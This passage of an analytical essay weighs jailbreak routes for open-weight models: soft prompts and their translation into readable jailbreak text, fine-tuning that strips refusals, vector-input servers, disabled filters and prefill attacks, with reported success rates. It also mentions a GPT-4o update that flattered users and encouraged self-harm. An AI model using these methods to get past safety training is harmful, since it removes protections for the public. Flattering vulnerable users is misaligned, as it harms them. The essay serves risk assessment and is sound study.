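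A person can type one of the prompts with a large weight into such a service, but that prompt may behave quite differently from the mixture. Suppose a reply has a probability of 1% under one prompt and 0.1% under another. With weights of +3 and −2, its probability in the mixture is about 51%, although it is unlikely under either prompt alone.

Jailbreaks would probably be an extreme case of this, because under ordinary prompts a safety-trained model gives compliant replies a very low probability. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that adding a second set of predictions to the first cannot make a very unlikely token likely unless the second has a very large weight. So a mixture that complies could consist of prompts that each lead to a refusal on their own. The LessWrong author claimed only that a decomposition might suggest ideas for other jailbreaks, which seems about right. It would at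 most hint at what the soft prompt does, and somebody would still have to write a prompt and test it.

### Are there enough prompts?

A reader objected that the 20 to 100 prompts the post proposed would be far too few. A model's vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, so each prediction is a list of around 50,000 numbers, and a soft prompt can mean almost anything. The reader gave the example of a soft prompt equivalent to an instruction to name a US state with an odd number of electoral votes, which no mixture of general instructions about tone and style would reproduce.

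The author replied that each decomposition would use 20 to 100 prompts, drawn from a much larger collection, in principle every possible text prompt. This answers the example, since the collection would include the instruction about electoral votes. But it makes the search enormous, as there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens. The author said the idea would be useful only if there is some way to find good decompositions and they are readable rather than noise. The author expected that good decompositions would be readable if they could be found, but thought the most likely outcome was that the experiment would show the idea to be bad, and why.

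The figure of 50,000 overstates the difficulty. A model computes every token's score from one internal vector, so the scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the vector has numbers. If the vector has 4,096 numbers, about 4,096 sufficiently different prompts could in principle reproduce any single prediction. A hundred prompts would still cover only about 2% of those directions.

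Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) give more encouraging evidence in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built large tables with a row for each prompt and columns for the model's token scores after many continuations. A modest number of patterns was enough to approximate the tables, which means that many rows were close to combinations of other rows. The importance of the *i*-th pattern fell roughly as *i*^−α, with α slightly above 1/2 for most tables. A fixed number of patterns gives the same accuracy for tables of any size only if α is above 1/2. For one model with 7 billion parameters, α was about 0.536, which is so close to that threshold that the approximation probably improves slowly as one adds prompts.

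Golowich and colleagues then tested something close to the LessWrong proposal, but with ordinary text as the targets instead of soft prompts. They represented each of 50 Wikipedia passages as a weighted combination of other prompts, then generated a 15-token continuation by running the model only on those other prompts. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's predictions on the actual passages than were those of an earlier checkpoint, or of the model when it was given less of the text.

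The method worked much less well when choosing the weights involved looking only at the first token after each prompt. It then predicted the first token well, but later ones significantly worse. A decomposition of a soft prompt would face the same problem, because it would have to match the soft prompt's effect throughout a reply. This matters especially for jailbreaks, because a reply that begins by agreeing can still turn into a refusal or nonsense.

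Another of their results casts doubt on the author's second condition. They repeated the experiment after scrambling the tokens of the other prompts into nonsense. The results were worse but still better than the alternatives, and most continuations showed clear traces of the target text. A combination of meaningless prompts can therefore reproduce much of the effect of a meaningful one, so a close fit does not guarantee that the combined prompts explain anything.

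Golowich and colleagues suggest that this might also lead to new jailbreaks, because a filter for harmful prompts would receive only nonsense. They did not test this. Such jailbreaks would add little for someone with an open-weight model, who can leave the filter out anyway.

### The result of the experiment

The author ran the experiment shortly after announcing it. An AI agent did almost all of the work, which took about 36 hours. In a follow-up post, the author answered "kinda" to the questions of whether one can decompose a soft prompt automatically and whether the result is readable and faithful. The author answered "not really" to whether a soft prompt can approximate a light form of fine-tuning.

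The author had little confidence in any of these answers because the agent had produced a huge amount of output, left out obvious follow-up tests, and written scripts that did not always do what its research log described. The author also concluded, with low confidence, that soft prompts are probably not a very exciting way to interpret models even if the decomposition works. The post contains no measurements, so it is weak evidence in either direction. It does not mention any attempt to decompose a jailbreak.

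### Reading a soft prompt through its nearest words

Researchers have tried other ways of turning soft prompts into text. The simplest is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the resulting text can be completely misleading.

They trained soft prompts for five text classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and added a term to the loss that rewarded vectors for lying close to a text of the researchers' choice:

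$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma \, \text{dist}(P, \text{text})$$

Here ℓ measures how badly the model does on the task, and γ sets how much closeness to the text counts. The 62 texts were instructions for unrelated tasks or random sentences. In four of the five tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with soft prompts trained without the extra term. One soft prompt sorted news articles into topics with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews, though its nearest words formed a line of computer code.

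This is possible because every vector in a region around each token's embedding has that token as its nearest word. Small differences within the region can have large effects after passing through all of the model's layers. The disguise reduced accuracy less in larger models, by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Soft prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better than those whose nearest words were irrelevant.

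Khashabi and colleagues warn that someone could use this to hide a malicious soft prompt. Their example is a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows its customers a harmless translation, while the soft prompt discriminates against a minority group. A decomposition would be harder to fool in this way, because it compares the model's predictions and not the positions of the vectors. But it can only find differences on the inputs used for the comparison, so it could miss a soft prompt that behaves badly only when a rare trigger appears.

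### Asking the model to describe a soft prompt

Ramati and colleagues' method, InSPEcT, uses the model itself to describe a soft prompt in words. It copies the internal states that the model computes for the soft prompt into a second run, in which the model is completing a list of task descriptions. If the model has processed the soft prompt as a task, it may then describe that task.

The researchers reported results for four classification tasks on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The best descriptions named all the categories and shared most of their words with a reference description. The researchers had written one reference for each task and used ChatGPT to paraphrase it. Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became longer and more accurate at the task.

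InSPEcT also revealed patterns that the researchers had not meant the soft prompts to learn. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and certain words happen to correlate with certain answers. These words appeared in the descriptions of soft prompts trained on the dataset, and when they did, the model tended to favor the associated answer. This suggests that the descriptions carry some information about what a soft prompt does beyond the name of the task. However, Ramati and colleagues state that the descriptions are not replacements for the soft prompts and may not make the model answer in the same way.

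A model's ability to describe a soft prompt seems to depend on how the soft prompt was trained. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a personal write-up, reports experiments on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. One soft prompt of four vectors imitated the instruction "Be concise." and removed 97% of the KL divergence between the model with and without that instruction. But when asked what the soft prompt meant, the model gave mostly unhelpful answers such as "Rewrite." Another soft prompt, which imitated an instruction to reply in Spanish, made the model give its descriptions in Spanish.

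The same write-up then describes training the vectors in place of the missing word in "Be ___." or "You should ___." This removed 99% of the divergence for the first instruction, and the model's answers now included "Be concise." word for word. The model also described the soft prompt for Spanish correctly, and in English.

The third target was a dark literary style that did not come from a text instruction. The soft prompt trained inside sentences imitated this style less closely than an ordinary soft prompt did, removing 66% of the divergence compared with 76%. The model described it as an instruction to imitate the novelist J. G. Ballard, but also as an instruction to imitate people who do not exist. Three targets on one small model are not much evidence. Someone who wants to conceal what a soft prompt does also has no reason to train it in the readable way.

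### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into written instructions. They took 539 language tasks, each with a written instruction, and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each task on Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model to produce each task's written instruction from its soft prompt. To test the translator, they translated soft prompts for 96 other tasks, gave the translations to the original model as ordinary prompts, and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

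The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on average and their translations 0.22, or about 32% as much. Descriptions from InSPEcT scored about 13% as much as the soft prompts, though Ramati and colleagues never intended them as replacement prompts. Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten translations for each task and kept the one that did best on the training examples.

The translations did nearly as well as the original written instructions, which describe the task correctly but scored only about 0.24. Most of the two-thirds drop in score from soft prompts to translations therefore comes from using a short written instruction rather than from the translator. A soft prompt is trained on hundreds of examples, so it can pick up the exact form of the expected answers and other regularities that a short instruction leaves out.

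Another limitation is that the translator learned from task instructions, so its translations describe the task but not how the soft prompt makes the model solve it. Translations can also be fluent but wrong. Given a soft prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale, the translator produced an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, requests to share a tweet, and other information. A person who saw only this translation could not detect the mistake.

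The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model that played no part in the training. Their scores rose there, as did those of the other fluent prompts. Information from a soft prompt can therefore be passed to a model whose weights are private, once it has been put into ordinary text. This doesn't show that a jailbreak would transfer equally well, because the tasks were all harmless and GPT-4o mini was willing to do them. A translated jailbreak would describe what the soft prompt makes the model do, perhaps as an instruction to answer harmful requests, and safety training teaches models to refuse such instructions.

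### Jailbreaks in readable text

Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, did turn optimised vectors into readable text that works as a jailbreak. The attack needs white-box access to the model on which it develops the text, but the finished text does not. They tested it on 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with three small open-weight models that are old by the standards of 2026. For comparison, they also tested similar-looking text that nobody had optimised, and an older attack that searches for text directly:

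| Model | Li and colleagues | Unoptimised text | Older text search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 2% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 51% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Phi-3 4B | 79% | 5.5% | 54.5% |

The low rates for unoptimised text show that the attack does not succeed merely by confusing the model with irrelevant words. The optimisation found something more effective than that, and the translation into text preserved some of it.

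These rates count a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase and repeats certain keywords from the request, so they can still include useless replies. For Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues also used a language model to score whether replies were harmful, specific and convincing. By this stricter measure, the success rate dropped from 42% to 28%. The older text search had a 25.5% success rate by the same measure, so searching through vectors added very little on this model. The vector method had a larger advantage on the other two models, but Li and colleagues did not report the stricter score for them.

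The attack developed a separate text for each request. When Li and colleagues looked for a single text that would work for many requests, the success rate was between 20% and 22% on all three models, far below the 93.6% that Schwinn and colleagues reported for a universal soft prompt on Llama 2. The two figures come from different requests and different ways of counting, so the exact size of the difference means little. Still, it suggests that much of the effect is lost when vectors are converted to text, as it was in the translations of harmless soft prompts.

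Li and colleagues then tested the texts unchanged on other models, adding Qwen 2.5 14B as a fourth model to test them on. Between about 8% and 31% of the texts worked on the new model. The rate was highest for texts moved from the larger Llama 2 to the smaller one. On Qwen, which belongs to a different family from the other three, it was between 9% and 13%.

These percentages overstate the overall success rate, because Li and colleagues transferred only texts that had already worked on the first model. The transferred texts succeeded on about 4.5% to 16% of all the requests. For the three models in the table, this is still more than unoptimised text achieved. All four models are open-weight, so these results don't show whether transferred text threatens today's closed models.

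The translated jailbreaks read like ordinary prose on subjects that have nothing to do with the request or with ignoring safety rules, so a person who read one would not guess what it does. This is the reverse of the harmless translations, which described the task well but kept only a third of the soft prompt's performance. The unrelated content also weakens the LessWrong author's suggestion that translating a soft prompt might give people ideas for other jailbreaks. Someone can copy one of these texts and try it on another model, but it contains no recognisable idea they could use to write a new one.

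## What fine-tuning brings out and what it can add

Someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the model to get past its refusals without any special prompt. Premise 2 depends largely on this, and premise 3 holds only if fine-tuning works about as well as a soft prompt and costs no more.

People fine-tune a model either to remove refusals, so that it will output what it has already learned, or to teach it something new. A soft prompt can also remove refusals, and Schwinn and colleagues found it about as effective on Llama 2 as a light fine-tune. Judging by the toy models of Petrov and colleagues, though, soft prompts are of little use for teaching a model something new.

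### The cost of removing refusals

Two groups of researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training at little cost. Qi and others fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that as few as ten harmful examples compromised the models' refusals, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recounts that Lermen and others undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. It also notes that Qi's group weakened refusals with harmless training data, so a developer can weaken them by accident.

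Ten fine-tuning examples contain very little information about any dangerous subject. If a model trained on them answers harmful requests on many other subjects, the content of those answers must come from pretraining.

Lermen's group kept the cost down with low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves each large matrix of weights *W* in place and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the correction has 65,536 numbers, fewer than a soft prompt of 20 vectors for the same model. But a fine-tune can correct many matrices throughout the model, while a soft prompt acts only through the input.

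The dollar figures cover computing but not the skill and time of the person doing the work. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but they remain concerned about highly motivated ones. However, only one person has to remove a model's safeguards and share the result. OpenAI researchers noted in 2025 that "uncensored" versions of many open models were already public. Users who can't fine-tune a model themselves can download one of these instead of using a soft prompt, and they pay nothing for the fine-tuning. In a pilot test, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that others had altered to remove refusals.

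### How much ability survives

A model that no longer refuses is useful to an attacker only if it can still answer well. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured both harmfulness and general ability in 21 open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. They ran nine kinds of attack that all assume full access to the weights. A judge scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 configurations. They kept the one with the most harmful replies among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

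Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, including five variants that other researchers had hardened against such attacks. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful data gave an average score of 0.82, and low-rank fine-tuning gave 0.81. The most effective attack, another form of fine-tuning, averaged 0.84. These scores are not attack success rates, and part of each score may predate the attack. For example, one version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 before anyone altered it and 0.90 afterwards.

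When the researchers removed the 10% limit on lost ability and looked only for the most harmful-looking replies, fine-tuning reduced one model's accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a model that complies with every request but has little ability left, much like the worst prompt attacks tested by Nikolić and colleagues. An attacker can avoid this by checking the model's ability and choosing a different configuration. Because the 10% limit is a maximum, the typical loss may be smaller, as it was when Nikolić and colleagues used fine-tuning.

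One of the nine attacks is close to a soft prompt, because it alters the model's internal representations of the input while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it made the replies only mildly more harmful, while fine-tuning made them much more harmful. This comparison is better evidence for premise 3 than the one by Schwinn and colleagues, because it tested both attacks with the same requests, judge and search for good configurations. It is also evidence against the idea that soft prompts might be the stronger attack. But it includes only one such attack, and a better-designed soft prompt might do better.

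In a preliminary test, low-rank fine-tuning gave scores of 0.86 for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for one with 70 billion, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Size alone did not protect these models, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

The experiments above mostly concern the first use of fine-tuning. OpenAI examined both uses before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on this one.

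For the first use, they trained a version to stop refusing. It refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, and with modest adjustments it kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For the second use, they trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

The main closed baseline was o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI had placed it below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. They also included three open-weight models for comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

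Fine-tuning improved the biology scores substantially, but much of the improvement came from removing refusals rather than adding capability. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where refusals were not the obstacle, the fine-tuned version stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to web browsing.

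Cybersecurity is a cleaner test of what fine-tuning can add, because the original model never refused in those evaluations. Further training raised its score on the hardest security puzzles slightly, within the margin of error. The other methods tested added at most four percentage points. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and the model had already been trained extensively to improve such general skills.

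The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it was one point ahead. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it about matched o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but another scored at or near its level on most of the tests without any fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and judged that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

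OpenAI was assessing its own product in this comparison. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the scores probably understate those models' worst-case abilities. This would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller than it looks. But they also had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

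They also examined whether reducing biology data in pretraining had helped. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, but the model scored about as well as expected from comparison with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, so the knowledge was apparently still there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports a much larger effect from filtering, but that filtering removed text about biological hazards, so the two results are compatible.

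Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could each add very little marginal risk over the one before and still, together, reach a dangerous level. Similarly, a new jailbreak method may add almost nothing to what fine-tuning already allows, while the danger from either method grows as models become more capable.

### Newer models and new abilities

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases. It argues that developers have to consider the range of versions others might make, since the released version will not be the only one in use. According to the Singapore Consensus, it remains unclear how to do this rigorously.

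Capability tests at least show what abilities a fine-tuner would start with. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The agencies running the test called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The agencies said Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial network access.

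Although these averages do not measure what a hostile fine-tune would add, they suggest that OpenAI's conclusions about gpt-oss are a poor guide to the absolute danger of open-weight models a year later. The tests were different, but gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, even after training for cybersecurity. Better base models seem to have mattered more for cyberattacks than anything an attacker could add to an older model.

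This does not generalise to every field. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (ICLR 2026), Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found that another form of fine-tuning made open models more capable in chemistry. If fine-tuning can add ability as well as remove refusals, it gives whoever holds the weights something a soft prompt probably cannot, which strengthens premise 3.

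### Turning a fine-tune into a soft prompt

A soft prompt can also be a copy of a fine-tune. The aim is to find vectors that make the original model predict what the fine-tuned model predicts. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the next token *t*, and *p_P*(*t*) the probability from the original model with soft prompt *P*. The KL divergence, the same measure as for decompositions, is then

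$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_P) = \sum_t q(t)\,\log\frac{q(t)}{p_P(t)}$$

Suppose only "yes" and "no" can come next. The fine-tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the original model gives it 0.1. The divergence between the two is about 1.76. If a soft prompt raises the original model's probability of "yes" to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04, a reduction of 98%.

Training lowers the average divergence over many texts and positions, but a low average can hide the differences that matter most for a jailbreak. If the divergence in a 200-token reply is 3 at the first token and 0.01 at each of the others, the average is only about 0.025, yet the first token may determine whether the model refuses. To find out whether the copy works as a jailbreak, one would also have to test its replies.

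The LessWrong author had expected soft prompts to approximate many low-rank fine-tunes well, but the experiment gave little support for this. The results of Petrov and colleagues give a reason to expect mixed success. A fine-tune should be fairly easy to copy if it mainly changes which of its known responses a model selects, and much harder if it teaches the model a new way of processing text. If so, soft prompts are best at copying the fine-tunes that add the least to a model, which probably include those that remove refusals.

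### Writing a prompt into the weights

The conversion in the other direction is called context distillation. A model with a prompt in front of its input serves as the teacher, and a copy without the prompt learns to make the same predictions. If θ are the original weights and θ′ those of the copy, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid P, x) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

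where *x* ranges over the texts used for training. *P* can be a text prompt or a soft prompt. Afterwards the copy behaves, on similar inputs, as if the prompt were always there. This direction is usually less constrained, because there are far more weights to adjust than there are numbers in a soft prompt.

Neither conversion offers much to an attacker who already has a fine-tuned model that complies. Turning that model into a soft prompt would take extra computing and probably lose some of the effect. The attacker would still need a copy of the original model that accepts vectors as input, and anyone who can run such a copy can usually run the fine-tuned version instead. The main gain would be a smaller file. Stored at two bytes per number, a soft prompt of 81,920 numbers takes up about 160 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion weights. But a low-rank fine-tune can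 also be stored in a fairly small file, since it only needs to contain the corrections.

There is also something circular about this route to a jailbreak. The LessWrong author thought one could probably find a jailbreaking soft prompt given "a bunch of jailbroken outputs", which means that somebody has already got past the refusals. (Schwinn and colleagues did not need such outputs, so this applies to copying a fine-tune and not to soft prompts in general.)

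Converting a fine-tune of an open-weight model into a soft prompt would be more useful to an attacker if they could then translate the soft prompt into text that works on closed models. Each step would lose some of the fine-tune's effect, and the translation loses a lot even for harmless tasks. The conversion may be more useful to an auditor, because a readable description of a suspicious fine-tune would be valuable even if it did not reproduce the behaviour.

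### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Gomes argues that fine-tuning is a risk not just for open-weight models but for any model that a company lets its customers fine-tune, which includes most commercial offerings. The attack by Qi's group also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights were private. If Gomes is right, restricting open weights would close one route to the attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

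If Gomes is right, the difference between open and closed models is smaller than people assumed in the LessWrong exchange. A customer of a closed model's fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the company changes the weights without showing them to the customer. The service lets the customer fine-tune the model without white-box access, but it doesn't let them train a soft prompt or put one into the model.

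Toh and Jain accept that the attack works on closed models but reply that the provider can detect it and revoke access. With open weights nobody can do either, and they add that the attack is far cheaper there. Detection is less reliable than their reply suggests. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuned models, using eight strong attacks and five harmless fine-tunes in more than 1,400 audits. Basic moderation of the training data could not detect the attacks. In its best configuration, the agent caught 56.2% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless cases.

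Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were hostile, the agent would catch five or six of them, miss the other four or five, and flag about 100 harmless jobs. Someone would have to review every flagged job. A provider can combine the agent with other checks, such as monitoring how customers use the finished model, but it can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's machine.

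The part about revoking access is stronger. OpenAI is now withdrawing the kind of service Gomes describes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on May 7, 2026, the company notified users of its self-serve fine-tuning platform about changes to its availability. An email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, says that existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, after which nobody can. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

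The email as quoted gives no safety reason, and the customer who posted it guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. OpenAI can end new fine-tuning of its closed models on a date it chooses, and can later shut down the versions that customers have made. It can do neither with gpt-oss. Gomes is right that keeping the weights private does not by itself prevent harmful fine-tuning, but a provider that keeps them private can still withdraw access if it discovers the problem late.

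## What holding the weights makes possible

The reader on LessWrong treated access as all or nothing, with people who have the weights on one side and people who can only type on the other. There are several levels in between, and premise 1 depends on which of them a soft prompt needs. Bengio and colleagues rank models by what the developer shares, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose developers publish the weights, the training data and the code. For jailbreaks, it is more useful to rank what a user can do to a running model:

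| Level of access | Who normally has it | What it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in and out | Anyone who uses a chat service | Text jailbreaks, asking repeatedly |
| Control of the reply's opening and of the randomness | Some customers who reach a model through code | Prefilling, asking repeatedly with more randomness |
| Token probabilities | Some of the same customers, often only for the likeliest tokens | Searching for text jailbreaks with feedback on each attempt |
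| Vector input | Users of a server whose operator has switched it on | Using a soft prompt |
| Gradients and activations | Holders of the weights | Finding a soft prompt, suppressing refusal while the model runs |
| Changing the weights | Holders of the weights and, indirectly, customers of fine-tuning services | Fine-tuning, suppressing refusal permanently |

Someone with the weights has all six levels. Others don't always gain them in this order. For example, a customer of a fine-tuning service can have the weights changed without seeing any gradients.

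Token probabilities help an attacker because they show how close a failed attempt came to working. If rewording a request raises the probability of a compliant reply from 0.01% to 1%, the model still refuses almost every time, so an attacker who sees only the text can't tell that the rewording helped. An attacker with access to the probabilities can see the improvement and build on it.

A company that hosts its own model can also remove a level of access it once offered. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to customers to fix the format of a reply or keep a character consistent in role-play. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a company that makes software for AI agents, notes that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Anthropic now returns an error when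 someone tries to prefill a model without support. Whatever the reason for the change, no developer could make it to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Finding a soft prompt and using one

Finding a soft prompt normally requires gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights. The finished vectors are a file small enough to send to anybody, so someone else can use the soft prompt if they have a way to feed the vectors into the right model.

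Even finding a soft prompt does not strictly require gradients. Someone who can send vectors to a model and see token probabilities could change one number in the soft prompt, check whether the loss went up or down, and repeat this for every other number. But for a soft prompt of 81,920 numbers, this method needs about 82,000 requests to learn what someone with the weights learns by running the model once forwards and once backwards. Each training step would take that many requests, and the universal soft prompt of Schwinn and colleagues took 90 steps. More efficient searches, such as varying the numbers in groups, need fewer requests but would still be slow compared with gradients.

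Ordinary chat services accept only text, so the question of who could use a soft prompt hardly arises for the best-known closed models. It does arise for open-weight models, because many people use them through someone else's server.

### Servers that accept vectors

Several widely available server programs can take vectors in place of text, including vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that the operator has to switch the feature on, and warns operators to do so only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. It does not mention jailbreaks. vLLM also accepts vectors and ordinary text in the same message, so someone with a finished soft prompt could add a request in plain words without needing a copy of any part of the model.

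NVIDIA offers the same feature in its own server software and recommends it for privacy. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes customers who turn sensitive text into vectors before sending it. This conversion requires only the model's embedding table or a compatible substitute. NVIDIA says that in another of its systems, requests containing vectors fail unless the operator has enabled the feature. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, about a version of vLLM for Amazon's AI chips, describes the more ordinary use of passing on vectors that another system has produced from an image or retrieved documents.

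These programs show that a setting, not a technical limit, blocks vector input. Because they are programs that companies install, their existence doesn't show that any public service accepts vectors from strangers. If an operator turns the setting on, users can run a soft prompt without holding the weights, a case that premise 1 leaves out. The same would be true if a service trained soft prompts for its customers from uploaded examples, as fine-tuning services do with weights.

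Such a user would mainly gain access to hardware, since anyone can download most of the models on these servers. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 335 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte, far more than a home computer can handle. A person who can't run it could send a soft prompt to a company that does.

The other gain is that the operator's text filters cannot read vectors directly. If the vectors stand for ordinary words, the operator can look them up in the model's own table and recover the text. This also makes the privacy benefit smaller than it sounds, at least against the operator. A soft prompt matches no words, and Khashabi and colleagues showed that its nearest words can be thoroughly misleading. The operator can still filter the replies, keep records and close the account without reading the input.

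Premise 1 therefore holds for finding a soft prompt, with the slow search through a server as a mostly theoretical exception. But it is too strong as a claim about everyone who could benefit from one, because people without the weights can send a soft prompt to a server that accepts vectors or, as Li and colleagues showed, use readable text that somebody else derived from optimised vectors. Sending vectors to a server probably matters little as long as operators accept them only from users they trust.

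### Why filters do not help on the user's own machine

Premise 2 concerns people who hold the weights. Their first advantage is that they can run the model without external safeguards, such as filters, and only have to get past its trained refusals. Users of a hosted service cannot skip these safeguards, because they run on the company's computers.

A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider this valuable but add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable the filter. A licence can forbid users from disabling it but cannot stop them. The filter is still useful to an honest company that builds a product on the model and wants to stop its customers from misusing it.

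The developer cannot monitor use either, because these models run on users' own computers and don't need the internet, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) reports.

A developer also cannot correct a mistake in open weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

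### Prefilling

The easiest way past the trained refusal is probably prefilling, because it needs no training and leaves the weights alone. A model chooses each token in view of everything before it, including the part of the reply it has already written. Let *x* be the request and *ŷ* a compliant opening. Without interference, the chance of a reply that starts with *ŷ* and goes on to help is

$$\Pr(\hat{y} \mid x)\;\Pr(\text{help} \mid x, \hat{y})$$

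Safety training mostly lowers the chance that the model opens its reply to a harmful request with *ŷ*. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and that a reply opening with *ŷ* goes on to comply 80% of the time. The model then produces a compliant reply that opens this way 0.08% of the time. A person who runs the model can start the reply with *ŷ* themselves, which raises the chance to 80%.

Prefilling resembles the jailbreaking soft prompts described earlier. Schwinn and colleagues trained their vectors only to make the model start complying. Someone who controls the reply can write that start themselves, without any optimisation.

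The largest test of the method is by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* tested 23 general strategies for the opening of the model's reply on 50 models from six providers. Its main test set has 179 plainly harmful requests, many of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A reply counted as a success only if one judge model called it harmful and another gave it at least four out of five for how much it would help someone do harm.

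Each of the 23 strategies came in five versions, so an attacker who used them all had 115 attempts at each request. As a baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefilling. The baseline matters most for DeepSeek R1, where repetition alone succeeded on 83% of the requests. Most of the other large recent models refused far more consistently.

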